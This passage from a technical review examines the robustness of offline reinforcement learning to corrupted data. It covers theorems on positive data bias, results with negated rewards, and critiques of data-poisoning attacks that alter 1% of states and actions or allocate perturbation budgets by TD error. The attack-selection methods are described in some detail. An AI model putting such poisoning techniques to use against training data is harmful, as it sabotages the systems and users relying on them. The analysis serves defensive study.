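where R̂ ranges over a class of false reward functions and π over the solutions for R̂. The smaller g is, the stronger the dataset's positive data bias. (Their definition uses 1/g and also requires that policies which nearly solve the problem lose only slightly more than g.)

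If the class contains every possible reward function and the best policy is among the supported ones, g is 20 for dataset A and 95 for B. If the class contains only functions that rank the supported policies correctly, such as those produced by reward shaping, g is 0 for both. So positive data bias depends on both the dataset and the false rewards one wants to guard against.

The main theorem has conditions on the data and on the learner. The recorded rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The optimal policy must have a finite concentrability coefficient, and so must the best policy in the constrained problem. A policy that leaves the data very rarely must not gain much apparent return by doing so, which is automatic when episodes have a fixed maximum length. Finally, the learner must be admissible to a high enough degree. Then, with high probability,

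$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ g+O(\iota),$$

where ι shrinks as the dataset and the learner's pessimism grow. The probability of leaving the data, averaged over time with discounting, is at most ι. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because a pessimistic learner does well if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias.

Like a certificate, the theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, but it doesn't limit how many rewards the attacker can change, so ε can be 1. This doesn't contradict the minimax lower bound by Zhang and colleagues. In their hard environments, the data cover good and bad choices alike, and the learner can distinguish them only by their rewards. In a positively biased dataset, the coverage itself distinguishes them, and an attacker who edits only rewards can't change the coverage.

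Under the theorem, an action counts as covered however rarely it appears in the data. If an expert takes a terrible action once in a thousand steps, that action is covered and g may be large. Li and colleagues mention this as a case where imitation can work well even though the data have no positive bias. A practical learner may avoid such a rare action, so the theorem can understate how much staying within the data protects it.

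### The algorithms proved to qualify

Li and colleagues prove admissibility for algorithms that implement pessimism in three ways.

| How the algorithm is pessimistic | Without a model of the environment | With a model of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Trains against an unfavourable value function or model | ATAC, PSPI | ARMOR, CPPO |
| Subtracts a penalty for uncertainty | VI-LCB | MOPO |
| Excludes rare actions or penalizes unfamiliar ones heavily | PPI, PQI | MOReL |

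All the proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and some slightly change the algorithm's set of value functions. They don't cover the neural-network versions, because the analysis doesn't account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data.

Li and colleagues tested IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer, but none of the three is on the list. The list isn't meant to be complete, so they may still qualify. But a good score for CQL with false rewards is only an observation, and doesn't confirm anything proved for CQL.

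### Scores with negated rewards

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, training about 16,000 agents. On D4RL, they trained each final configuration with ten random seeds and tested every policy over 50 episodes.

They also removed the terminal transitions, in which the robot falls and the episode ends, from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets with false rewards. Otherwise, a policy could have stayed within the data by falling. To separate the effect of removing these transitions from the effect of the false rewards, they also trained four of the algorithms on true rewards with the transitions removed. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, and the Decision Transformer doesn't use terminal signals.

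| Dataset and rewards | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, true | 84.8 | 94.5 | 57.4 | 85.0 | 62.4 |
| Hopper medium, true, no terminals | 88.1 | 87.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 | – |
| Hopper medium, negated | 91.5 | 89.4 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 62.6 |
| Walker2d medium, true | 86.8 | 87.7 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 76.6 |
| Walker2d medium, true, no terminals | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 2.1 | – |
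| Walker2d medium, negated | 72.7 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 14.5 | 75.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, true | 91.5 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, negated | 41.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 42.4 | 78.3 |

Negating the rewards did no harm on Hopper's medium data. On Walker2d's medium data, ATAC and PSPI lost between 8 and 14 points compared with training on true rewards without terminal transitions, so the Walker2d dataset behaves much like dataset A.

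Negating the rewards can't be the main cause of CQL's fall from 81.4 to 14.5 on Walker2d, because CQL scored only 2.1 with the true rewards once the terminal transitions were removed. IQL also did better with negated rewards than with true ones in the matched comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that value estimates become less stable when the data contain no terminal signals. This may also help explain why Xu and colleagues measured 67.7 for CQL with inverted rewards on the same dataset.

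With negated rewards on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, four of the algorithms scored about 40, close to the medium dataset's average of 40.7. The false rewards thus moved them from the expert's behaviour to the medium policy's, but not much further. The training data also contains a few trajectories that score near 0, but the four algorithms didn't imitate them, presumably because they are rare. An algorithm that stays less close to the data can do worse, like TD3+BC, which scored 13.1 in the test by Xu and colleagues.

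Negating the rewards hardly changed the Decision Transformer's performance on any of the three datasets. Li and colleagues think this may be because it doesn't explicitly maximize return. This insensitivity has a drawback, since with true rewards the Decision Transformer scored 13 points less than ATAC on the HalfCheetah data.

These scores are probably better than a user could expect in practice. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, by measuring true performance in the simulator. For ATAC, the most pessimistic of four settings was best on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets with negated rewards, but on only 4 with true rewards. A user who doesn't know that the rewards are false has no reason to choose the more pessimistic setting, and can't compare the settings without a simulator. The tuning was also noisy. On Hopper's medium-expert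 data with random rewards, PSPI scored 101.1 in the two tuning runs and 58.8 in the ten final runs.

### Why longer trajectories protect the learner

Li and colleagues attribute much of the protection on Hopper and Walker2d to length bias, meaning that longer trajectories in the data have returns closer to the best possible. Episodes end when the robot falls, so a long trajectory is usually a good one. A learner that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore tends to behave well, whatever rewards it is trained on.

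On Hopper's medium data, nearly all of the improvement that ATAC's policy from negated rewards made over the data came from hopping for longer rather than faster. The average recorded episode lasts 457 steps and scores 44.3, while the policy stayed up for 998 steps and scored 91.5. At the data's average score per step, 998 steps would score about 96.

Suppose episodes last at most H steps and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every full-length trajectory in the data falls at most g short of the best return, and that a policy leaves the data with probability at most p. The policy loses at most H if it leaves the data and at most g if it stays, because its trajectory is then one of the full-length trajectories in the data. Its expected loss is therefore at most g + pH.

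This argument works for data from a single policy but can fail when several policies collected the data. For example, a task might have ten steps, each with a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. Ten policies each take the bad action once, at a different step, so every recorded trajectory earns 9 out of 10. Together, the trajectories cover the bad action at every step. A learner trained on negated rewards can therefore take all ten bad actions using only state-action pairs in the data, and earn a true reward of 0. Li and colleagues overlook this possibility in their proof because they treat any path through covered state-action pairs as if it were one of the recorded trajectories.

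### Where the data protect less

The varied behaviour in the medium-replay datasets gives a robot more ways to stay upright. On the Hopper dataset, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with true rewards to 48.1 with negated rewards, and PSPI's fell from 101.4 to 31.0. On the Walker2d dataset, ATAC's score fell from about 85 to 42.3, and PSPI's fell from about 85 to 56.2.

PSPI's policy, which scored 31.0 on Hopper, kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps in every test. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for each upright step, and 1,000 points of raw return correspond to a normalized score of about 31. The robot must therefore have made almost no net progress, so it was probably standing still or hopping on the spot. PSPI had found a policy that stays within the data and earns as little as possible for moving forward. The medium data seems to contain no comparable way to stay upright without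 hopping forward.

On Hopper's random data, where the average episode lasts 22 steps, the policy ATAC learned from negated rewards stayed upright for 959 steps and scored 30.5. This is far above the data's average score of 1.2, but by the same calculation, nearly all of it comes from staying upright. With true rewards, removing the terminal transitions had already raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8.

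HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias, and any protection has to come from the data containing little bad behaviour. On the medium data, learners with negated rewards scored between 34.7 and 43.0, roughly the average of the data, while most of them had reached 49 to 57 with true rewards. They still performed about as well as the policy that collected the data, but lost most of the improvement they could have made on it.

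The expert data protect better because an algorithm can stay close to them only by acting much like the expert. All five algorithms scored at least 89 when trained on HalfCheetah's expert data with negated rewards. In theory, data from an optimal policy have g = 0 for every reward function.

### Tasks that end on success

The Meta-World tasks, such as opening a door or inserting a peg, have a different kind of length bias. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts, 10 by a scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with random noise. They ended each attempt when the robot succeeded or after 500 steps. A pessimistic learner can treat success as a state it stays in forever, whereas the data for a failed attempt eventually run out.

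When trained with negated rewards, ATAC inserted the peg in 92% of tests and PSPI in 91%, compared with 58% for behavioural cloning. Both did slightly better than with the true rewards, even though negation gave the robot a positive reward for every step it spent failing. Negating the rewards reduced IQL's success rate from 60% to 11% on the same task, and ATAC's from 48% to 27% on a pushing task.

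The protection came partly from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. They marked success as the end of an episode, which tells the learner something about the goal even if every reward is false. In the original Meta-World environment, successful and failed episodes have the same length, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally have no positive bias.

They also tested whether staying within safe data leads to safe behaviour. They took 16 datasets with safety costs, removed every transition that had a cost, and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the correct rewards. ATAC, which has no safety mechanism of its own, met the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. Its cost was about 3 to 6 times the limit on the four tasks that involve driving or moving in a circle.

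### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose to estimate data bias by training one algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards and measuring the true returns. If J_min is the lowest of the three and Ĵ* an estimate of the optimal return, the estimate is

$$\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\{\hat J^{*}-J_{\min},\,0\}}.$$

It is infinite when even the worst run reaches the optimal return. With an optimal score of 100, ATAC's results give about 11.8 for Hopper's medium data, 3.7 for Walker2d's and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data.

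The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. For Walker2d's medium data, CQL's results give 1.01, which would mean almost no positive bias. The estimate is also based on only three kinds of false reward. It requires testing policies in the environment, which is easy on a benchmark but not for a hospital with only patient records.

These runs help interpret claims of robustness on benchmarks. If an algorithm keeps its score on Hopper's medium data when 30% of the rewards are corrupted, the result is little evidence that the algorithm itself is robust, since ATAC kept its score when every reward was wrong. Li and colleagues recommend training on false rewards as a standard control. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies learning rewards from human preferences, introduces a dataset designed to reflect the effect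 of the estimated rewards.

There appears to be no direct retest of these experiments, but related work studies datasets with missing rewards. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use transitions without reward labels by estimating a lower bound on the reward. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) gives an error bound that follows similar logic to the theorem by Li and colleagues. Because pessimism keeps the policy within the data, one part of the error depends only on the dataset's coverage, not on which transitions have reward labels. Missing labels are easier to handle than false ones, though, because the dataset shows which rewards are missing.

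### What the protection requires

The theorem covers changes to rewards, but not to states, actions or next states, which can alter what counts as staying within the data.

The limit on the size of the rewards also matters, because if a learner gives unseen actions a fixed default value, an attacker can make them look best by lowering all the recorded rewards far enough. ATAC and PSPI, as Li and colleagues ran them, guard against this by lowering their value limit along with the lowest recorded reward.

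Removing the terminal transitions also requires knowing that falling is bad, which a user can't learn from the false rewards. If the transitions stay in the data, negated rewards can make an early fall look attractive, because each additional step of successful hopping lowers the apparent return.

A dataset can be biased against what the user wants. If the best possible return is 100 but the supported policies all return between 10 and 20, changing the rewards can have little effect on the learned policy's return, whether an attacker corrupts them or the user corrects them. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner may likewise reproduce social biases in recorded decisions, even after someone has relabelled the data with better rewards.

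## Value-error arguments and attacks on states, actions and transitions

The protection Li and colleagues proved holds only if the attacker leaves states, actions and next states unchanged. An attacker who edits them can remove good behaviour from the data or add bad behaviour. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing the states and actions in 1% of a dataset cut the returns of four algorithms by an average of 90%. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu and Li, 2025), an unreviewed technical report, gives drops in return of up to 85% on a walking robot. Both papers give mathematical arguments for their attacks, but these concern errors in value estimates, not the return of the learned policy.

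### How value errors relate to lost return

A value error lowers the return only if it changes which action has the highest estimated value. The true values of the cart's road and track are 1.8 and 1. If an attack raises both estimates by 100, the cart still takes the road and loses nothing. If the attack raises only the track's estimate by 0.81, the cart takes the track and loses 0.8.

Theorists can prove a limit in one direction. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. From their lemmas, it follows that

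$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\,b,$$

where b is the root-mean-square Bellman error over the data. (The Bellman error of a state-action pair is its TD error averaged over the possible next states.) The factor √C appears because the error is small on average over the data, while the policy may visit pairs that the data rarely contain. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for Bellman errors that add up over future steps, and the other for the wrong choices that the policy makes along the way.

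This C has to cover every state-action pair and every distribution that any policy could produce at any time step. A dataset recorded from one policy will usually have an infinite or very large C, so the bound may give no useful limit even without an attack. The bound can be too loose even when coverage is good. With γ = 0.99, C = 5, b = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a loss of 447, although no policy can have a return above 100.

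For episodes of H steps, *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding limit as 2H√C times the root-mean-square Bellman error. With H = 10 and the same C and b, the limit is about 0.45. If an attack raises C from 5 to 20, the limit doubles to about 0.9, but the actual loss could be zero before and after the attack.

### From single steps to sequences

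Zhou and colleagues start from a bound of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[Q^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}\,C}{1-\gamma}\,b,$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward and b now stands for the learner's fitting error on the data. They attribute it to earlier analyses, including the one by Chen and Jiang, whose own bound has a different form.

They then consider sequences τ of l consecutive state-action pairs and define a sequence-level concentrability coefficient,

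$$C_{\text{seq}}=\max_{\tau\ \text{in the data}}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

which compares how often the policy and the data produce the same sequence. The probability of a sequence is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities depend only on the environment, so they cancel. This leaves one ratio wₜ for each step, which is the policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the probability in the data:

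$$\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}=w_0\,w_1\cdots w_{l-1}\ \le\ C^{\,l}.$$

Putting C^l in place of C gives their final result,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{l-1}\gamma^{t}\big(Q^{\pi^{*}}(s_t,a_t)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}\,C^{\,l}}{1-\gamma}\,b.$$

With C = 5 and sequences of five steps, C^l is 3,125. Zhou and colleagues infer that rare sequences can amplify errors exponentially, and that an attacker should therefore make those sequences even rarer.

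The step to C^l doesn't hold in general. C compares how often a state-action pair occurs under the policy and in the data, while the product compares how likely an action is in a given state. Suppose a working robot gets stuck with a probability of 1% per step. The recorded policy frees a stuck robot with a probability of 1% per step, while the learned policy frees it at once. The robot spends half of its steps stuck in the data, but only about 1% under the learned policy. Each state-action pair that occurs under the learned policy is 1.98 times as common there as in the data, so C = 1.98 and C² is about 3.9. However, the two-step sequence in which a working robot gets stuck and then breaks free is 198 times as common. The inequality would hold if C were the largest ratio of action probabilities and the sequences' starting states were equally common under the learned policy and in the data.

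Their bound on the sum also need not grow exponentially. If the single-step bound holds and a sequence starts at a random point of the policy's discounted trajectory, the discounted error at each of its l steps is at most that bound, so the sum is at most l times the single-step bound. For C = 5 and l = 5, the factor is 25 instead of 3,125.

Even a tight version of the inequality wouldn't bound the lost return, because the left-hand side compares the optimal policy and the learned one only after both have taken the learned policy's action. If the cart drives into the field, the trip ends under either policy, so the difference is zero, even though choosing the field instead of the road lowers its return by 11.8.

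Some environments are exponentially hard to learn. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which each choice leads to a new branch and one leaf has a slightly higher average reward than the others. With two choices at each of 20 steps, the tree has about a million leaves. They prove that the amount of data needed to find the best leaf grows exponentially with the tree's depth, even if the learner can choose how the data are distributed. This result concerns the difficulty of finding a slightly better policy from clean data, so it doesn't imply that removing a rare sequence from a dataset destroys a policy the learner could otherwise have found.

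### What happens when the rare sequence disappears

The attack by Zhou and colleagues aims to raise C_seq by turning rare sequences into common ones. However, the maximum in C_seq is taken only over sequences that occur in the data. In the following example, the attacker relabels right turns as driving straight.

| Sequence | Share under the policy | Share in clean data | After converting half the right turns | After converting all of them |
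|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 60% | 60% | 60.5% | 61% |
| Turn left | 30% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Turn right | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| C_seq | | 10 | 20 | 0.98 |

Converting half of the right turns doubles the coefficient, but converting all of them lowers it to less than a tenth of its original value. By this definition, an attack that completely succeeds makes the error bound smaller. The single-step coefficient has the same problem because Zhou and colleagues also restrict it to pairs in the data, so the coefficient for driving into the cart's field is 0 instead of infinity.

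If the definition included unseen sequences, the coefficient would become infinite once the data contained no right turns. That fits the idea of the attack better, but an infinite upper bound is compatible with any loss, including none. A pessimistic learner might stop turning right and lose whatever reward right turns had earned.

The derivation also assumes that the data come from the real environment, which is why the transition probabilities cancel. An attacker who edits a state or action but keeps the recorded next state can break this assumption, because the tuple then describes a transition that may never happen. The derivation accounts for the poisoned dataset's reduced coverage but not for these false transitions.

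### Measured damage from changing 1% of the data

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on D4RL's medium datasets for three robots, each with a million steps, and on a lane-driving task in the CARLA simulator with 100,000 samples. The robots' states are continuous, so exact sequences almost never repeat and the coefficient can't be computed directly. The attack groups similar state-action pairs, counts how often each pattern of groups occurs, and alters the samples that belong to rare patterns.

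In the main experiments, no entry of a state or action could change by more than 5% of the largest entry in the same vector. This limit can be large relative to small entries. If a state contains a velocity of 5 and a joint angle of 0.1, the angle can change by almost 0.25.

The table shows raw returns on clean data and after the attack altered 1% of the dataset.

| Learner | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | CARLA |
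|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,132 → 263 | 3,158 → 234 | 4,822 → 513 | 191 → 30 |
| BEAR | 2,593 → 172 | 2,119 → 131 | 4,290 → 421 | 89 → 11 |
| BCQ | 2,341 → 223 | 2,823 → 203 | 4,694 → 772 | 466 → 72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 744 → 62 | 3,450 → 226 | 4,017 → 400 | 384 → 70 |

These results produced the 90% figure in the abstract by Zhou and colleagues. They require an attacker who first trains an agent on the clean data and groups the samples by that agent's internal features. When the attacker grouped the raw states and actions instead, the average fall was 83%. Altering 5% of the dataset raised the averages to 93% with learned features and 89% without them. In a separate test with 1% of the data altered, AWAC lost 85% on Walker2d.

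Falls this large are unlikely to be noise, but one of the clean returns looks wrong. Behavioural cloning had a return of 3,450 on Hopper, which is more than D4RL's expert return and almost four times what Fu and colleagues measured for the same method on Hopper's medium data. A method that imitates medium-level behaviour shouldn't outperform an expert. Zhou and colleagues also list only one random seed for the robot tasks and one for driving, so the results don't show how much the returns vary between training runs.

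The percentages may also overstate the loss in the discounted return J. For example, CQL's poisoned policy on Hopper would get its return of 234 if it hopped as well as the clean policy for 74 steps and then fell. In that case, it would lose 93% of the benchmark return but, with γ = 0.99, only about 48% of J.

### Does lost coverage explain the damage?

Behavioural cloning lost between 82% and 93% of its return under the attack, even though it has no value function and so the bound doesn't apply to it. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack works on many kinds of algorithms. It also suggests that something other than amplified value errors can cause the damage.

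Zhou and colleagues also tried deleting the samples with rare patterns. Deletion reduces coverage without adding false transitions, so it should do about as much damage as the full attack if lost coverage is the main cause. It did less damage, which they explain by noting that the full attack also changes the distribution of common patterns. False transitions are another possible reason, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

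Another experiment compared changes to five consecutive steps with changes to five separate steps from the same ten-step sequence. CQL's return on Walker2d was always lower after the consecutive changes, but the difference was small:

| Share altered and grouping method | Five consecutive steps | Five separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, raw data | 478 | 539 |
| 1%, learned features | 377 | 419 |
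| 5%, raw data | 372 | 443 |
| 5%, learned features | 243 | 348 |

The largest difference is about 3% of the clean return of 3,132. All four comparisons point the same way, but without repeated training runs, any one difference could be due to chance. A version of CQL that estimates returns over five steps lost more than the ordinary version, with a final return of 297 compared with 438. This is consistent with sequences playing some part, but it doesn't indicate exponential growth.

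The way the attack counts patterns mattered more. It merges several consecutive steps of similar behaviour into one, so a long straight drive followed by a turn becomes a short pattern. The attack reduced CQL's return on Walker2d to 438 with this merging, but only to 971 without it. The coefficient C_seq doesn't include this merging, so the theory can't explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also limited the attacker to a randomly chosen stretch containing 1% of the data. CQL's return on Walker2d still fell by 70%, to 952. An attacker who sees only that stretch can't count how often a pattern occurs in the rest of the dataset, so a pattern's rarity overall probably accounts for only part of the damage.

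### The argument for targeting large TD errors

Qiu and Li choose samples by TD error instead of rarity. Their argument uses influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one training sample counted slightly more.

Suppose the weights θ of a value network minimize the average loss over the dataset, and the loss of sample i is half the square of its TD error eᵢ. If sample i gets a little more weight, the network's weights move by an amount proportional to

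$$e_i\,\mathcal{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s_i,a_i).$$

The gradient ∇Q measures how the sample's value estimate depends on the network's weights. The Hessian 𝓗, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains the weights. Qiu and Li drop the inverse Hessian because it requires too much computation, and the size of ∇Q because they expect it to vary smoothly. This leaves the TD error as their measure of a sample's importance.

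Dropping the Hessian can reverse the ranking. Suppose a tabular value function is estimated from 1,000 samples for one state-action pair and two samples for another. Adding a copy of a sample with a TD error of 1 to the first pair moves that pair's estimate by about 0.001. Adding a copy of a sample with a TD error of 0.1 to the second pair moves its estimate by about 0.033. The sample with the smaller TD error has over 30 times the influence because its pair has less data.

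The formula also treats the target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) as fixed, although the next state's value depends on the same network weights. Many deep algorithms do keep the target fixed between updates, but they then solve a series of regression problems instead of minimizing a single loss. Chen and Jiang note that such a series may oscillate and never converge, whereas the influence formula requires weights at a minimum of the loss.

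The loss also leaves out the learner's pessimism. A sample with a small TD error may still matter because it determines which actions the learner treats as supported.

A more basic problem is that the formula describes the effect of counting a sample more heavily, while the attack changes the sample's contents. Raising a recorded reward by one unit raises the TD error by one unit, so a small change to the reward moves the weights in proportion to 𝓗⁻¹∇Q, regardless of the original TD error. For example, if a state-action pair appears only once in the data, a tabular learner fits it exactly and its TD error is zero. A rule based on TD error would not select that sample, but changing its reward by 1 changes the pair's value by 1. For changes to states and actions, only part of the effect grows with the TD error.

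A large TD error can also result from chance. Chen and Jiang show that, even with unlimited data, the average squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus a term for the randomness of the next state. A sample with an unusual outcome may have a large TD error even if the value estimate is correct.

### Dividing a squared budget

Having chosen TD error as the measure, Qiu and Li ask how to divide a budget among the samples. Let xᵢ be the size of the change to sample i and B the total squared budget. They solve

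$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i |e_i|\,x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i^{2}\le B.$$

With a multiplier λ for the budget, the condition for a maximum is |eᵢ| = 2λxᵢ. The change to each sample must therefore be proportional to its TD error:

$$x_i=\sqrt{B}\,\frac{|e_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^{2}}}.$$

Suppose three samples have TD errors of 6, 3 and 2, and B = 0.49.

| Division of the budget | Changes to the samples | Weighted sum |
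|---|---|---|
| Proportional to TD error | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Equal | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 4.4 |
| Everything on the largest | 0.7, 0, 0 | 4.2 |

The proportional division is best because the budget limits the sum of squared changes, so large changes use disproportionately more of it. If the budget instead limited the sum of the changes to 1.1, the attacker would do best to put everything on the sample with the largest TD error, for a weighted sum of 6.6. Applied literally, proportional division also changes every sample whose TD error isn't exactly zero, so the contamination fraction ε would be close to 1 even if most changes were tiny.

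This solution is correct for the stated problem, but the weighted sum doesn't measure lost return. The sum assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect and that the effects of different changes add up. In a value network, changes to different samples may cancel out or raise the values of all actions equally, leaving the policy unchanged.

### Results on Walker2d

Qiu and Li tested four learners and averaged the returns over five seeds. Their main table compares four attacks. The first adds random noise to random samples, and the second changes random samples in the direction that increases the TD error. The third, local greedy, picks the samples with the largest TD errors and changes each by the same maximum amount. The fourth is the new method, global allocation, which uses the proportional rule. The returns at the strongest setting follow.

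| Learner | Clean | Random noise | Random samples, chosen direction | Local greedy | Global allocation | Fall under global allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 | 81.7% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 | 82.5% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 | 85.1% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 | 32.7% |

Most of the damage doesn't depend on the proportional rule. For CQL, local greedy lowered the return by 2,789, and global allocation lowered it by another 248, or 8% of the total fall. That share was 5% for BCQ, 7% for BEAR and 16% for IQL. Choosing the direction of the changes and targeting samples with large TD errors had much larger effects than global allocation at this setting.

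In Qiu and Li's table, global allocation did the most damage in 27 of the 28 combinations of learner and setting. They write that it beat local greedy in all configurations, but at the second-strongest setting, CQL's return was 859 under local greedy and 924 under global allocation. They don't report how much the returns varied between seeds, so this 65-point difference could be noise, though the consistency of the other results suggests that global allocation has a real advantage on this robot.

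The evidence against using TD error to select samples is stronger for attacks on IQL. At the three weakest settings, local greedy, which selects samples by TD error, did less damage than changing random samples, with returns of 1,608, 1,647 and 1,715 compared with 1,496, 1,542 and 1,564. One would expect the opposite if TD error reliably identified the most important samples. The loss in the influence argument computes targets by maximizing over actions, and IQL doesn't, so the argument fits IQL less well.

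IQL's smaller percentage fall is also hard to interpret because its clean return was less than half of CQL's. The two algorithms scored similarly in Li and colleagues' tests on Walker2d's medium data with true rewards. The IQL policies in this experiment may have been poorly tuned or trained on different data. Qiu and Li used medium and medium-replay datasets but don't specify which one the table describes. Even so, IQL ended with the highest return of the four, so its smaller fall isn't only a result of its lower clean return.

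Each setting in the table pairs two numbers, apparently the share of samples altered and the size of the change. The settings range from 1% of samples changed by 0.5 in the top row to 10% changed by 0.05 in the bottom row. Share times size is about the same in every row, but share times squared size, which corresponds to the squared budget, is ten times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. Under global allocation, CQL's return was 681 in the top row and 2,693 in the bottom row, so a few large changes did far more harm than many small ones with a similar total.

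Selecting samples by importance doesn't always add so much damage. He and colleagues replaced recorded actions in D4RL's medium-expert data. Across six combinations of learner and robot, choosing the actions at random caused 56% to 97% of the fall in score that their own selection method did. BCQ's score on HalfCheetah fell from 86.7 to 24.8 with random selection and to 23.2 with their method. The gap was largest for IQL on Walker2d, where the score fell from 109.9 to 62.4 with random selection and to 25.7 with their method. They replaced actions outright instead of adding a limited change, which may explain why the choice of sample mattered less.

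### Theorems, heuristics and measurements

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Value errors on clean data limit the loss of a policy that maximizes estimated value | Theorem, giving an upper bound only |
| C_seq is at most C^l | False in general for C as Zhou and colleagues define it |
| Removing rare sequences increases the learner's error | Heuristic |
| Changes proportional to TD error maximize the weighted sum under a squared budget | Theorem about that sum |
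| A larger weighted sum lowers the learned policy's return | Heuristic |
| The attacks lowered returns on the tested datasets | Measurement |

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Qiu and Li prove an attack guarantee. To do so, they would have to show that their changes make bad actions look better than good ones to a specified learner, by more than that learner's slack. In an extended abstract, He and colleagues claim to prove that replacing key actions pushes the learned policy's return below a chosen threshold. They don't state the theorem or its assumptions there, so it's unclear which learners the guarantee would cover.

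## How the same corruption affects different algorithms

The attacks by Zhou and colleagues and by Qiu and Li damaged every learner they were tested on, but by different amounts, and the arguments behind the attacks don't predict which learner's performance will drop most. The learners' training rules are a better guide, because an altered entry can affect only the parts of training that use it. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic comparison in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, where they corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states one at a time and trained seven learners on the results.

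### Four training rules

CQL fits action values by minimizing

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^{2}\Big],$$

where a′ is an action that the current policy would take in the next state, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. The squared term shrinks the TD error. The term with weight α is the penalty, which lowers the highest values in each state and raises those of recorded actions. The policy then favours actions with high Q.

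TD3+BC learns Q from TD errors without such a penalty, using the lower of two networks' estimates in its targets. Its pessimism comes from the policy, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^{2}\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{average of }|Q|}.$$

The squared distance to the recorded action a is the cloning term, and 2.5 is the usual setting.

IQL fits two value functions. Q(s, a) is a least-squares fit to r + γv(s′), and v(s) is a fit to the Q values of recorded actions in which an error counts τ if Q is above v and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ above 0.5, v lies closer to the better recorded actions. The policy maximizes

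$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-v(s))}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],$$

so it imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those whose advantage, Q − v, is higher.

The Decision Transformer learns to predict each recorded action from the recent returns-to-go, states and actions, without using a value function. The return-to-go at a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory.

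### One inflated reward

Suppose an attacker again raises one of the cart's 20 track rewards from 1 to 21. A learner that only averages rewards then estimates the track's value as 2 and chooses it. Any altered reward above 17 would have led to the same choice.

In a table, CQL's penalty pushes the unrecorded field's value down without limit. For a recorded action, the estimate settles at

$$Q=\text{average target}-\alpha\Big(\frac{p}{m}-1\Big),$$

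where m is the action's share of the tuples in that state and p is its share of the sum of e^Q. With α = 1, this gives 1.95 for the road and 1.69 for the track, so CQL stays on the road. The track makes up only a third of the tuples at the junction, and the penalty lowers an action whose share of e^Q exceeds its share of the data. If the attacker had inflated the more common action, the same term would have worked in the attacker's favour.

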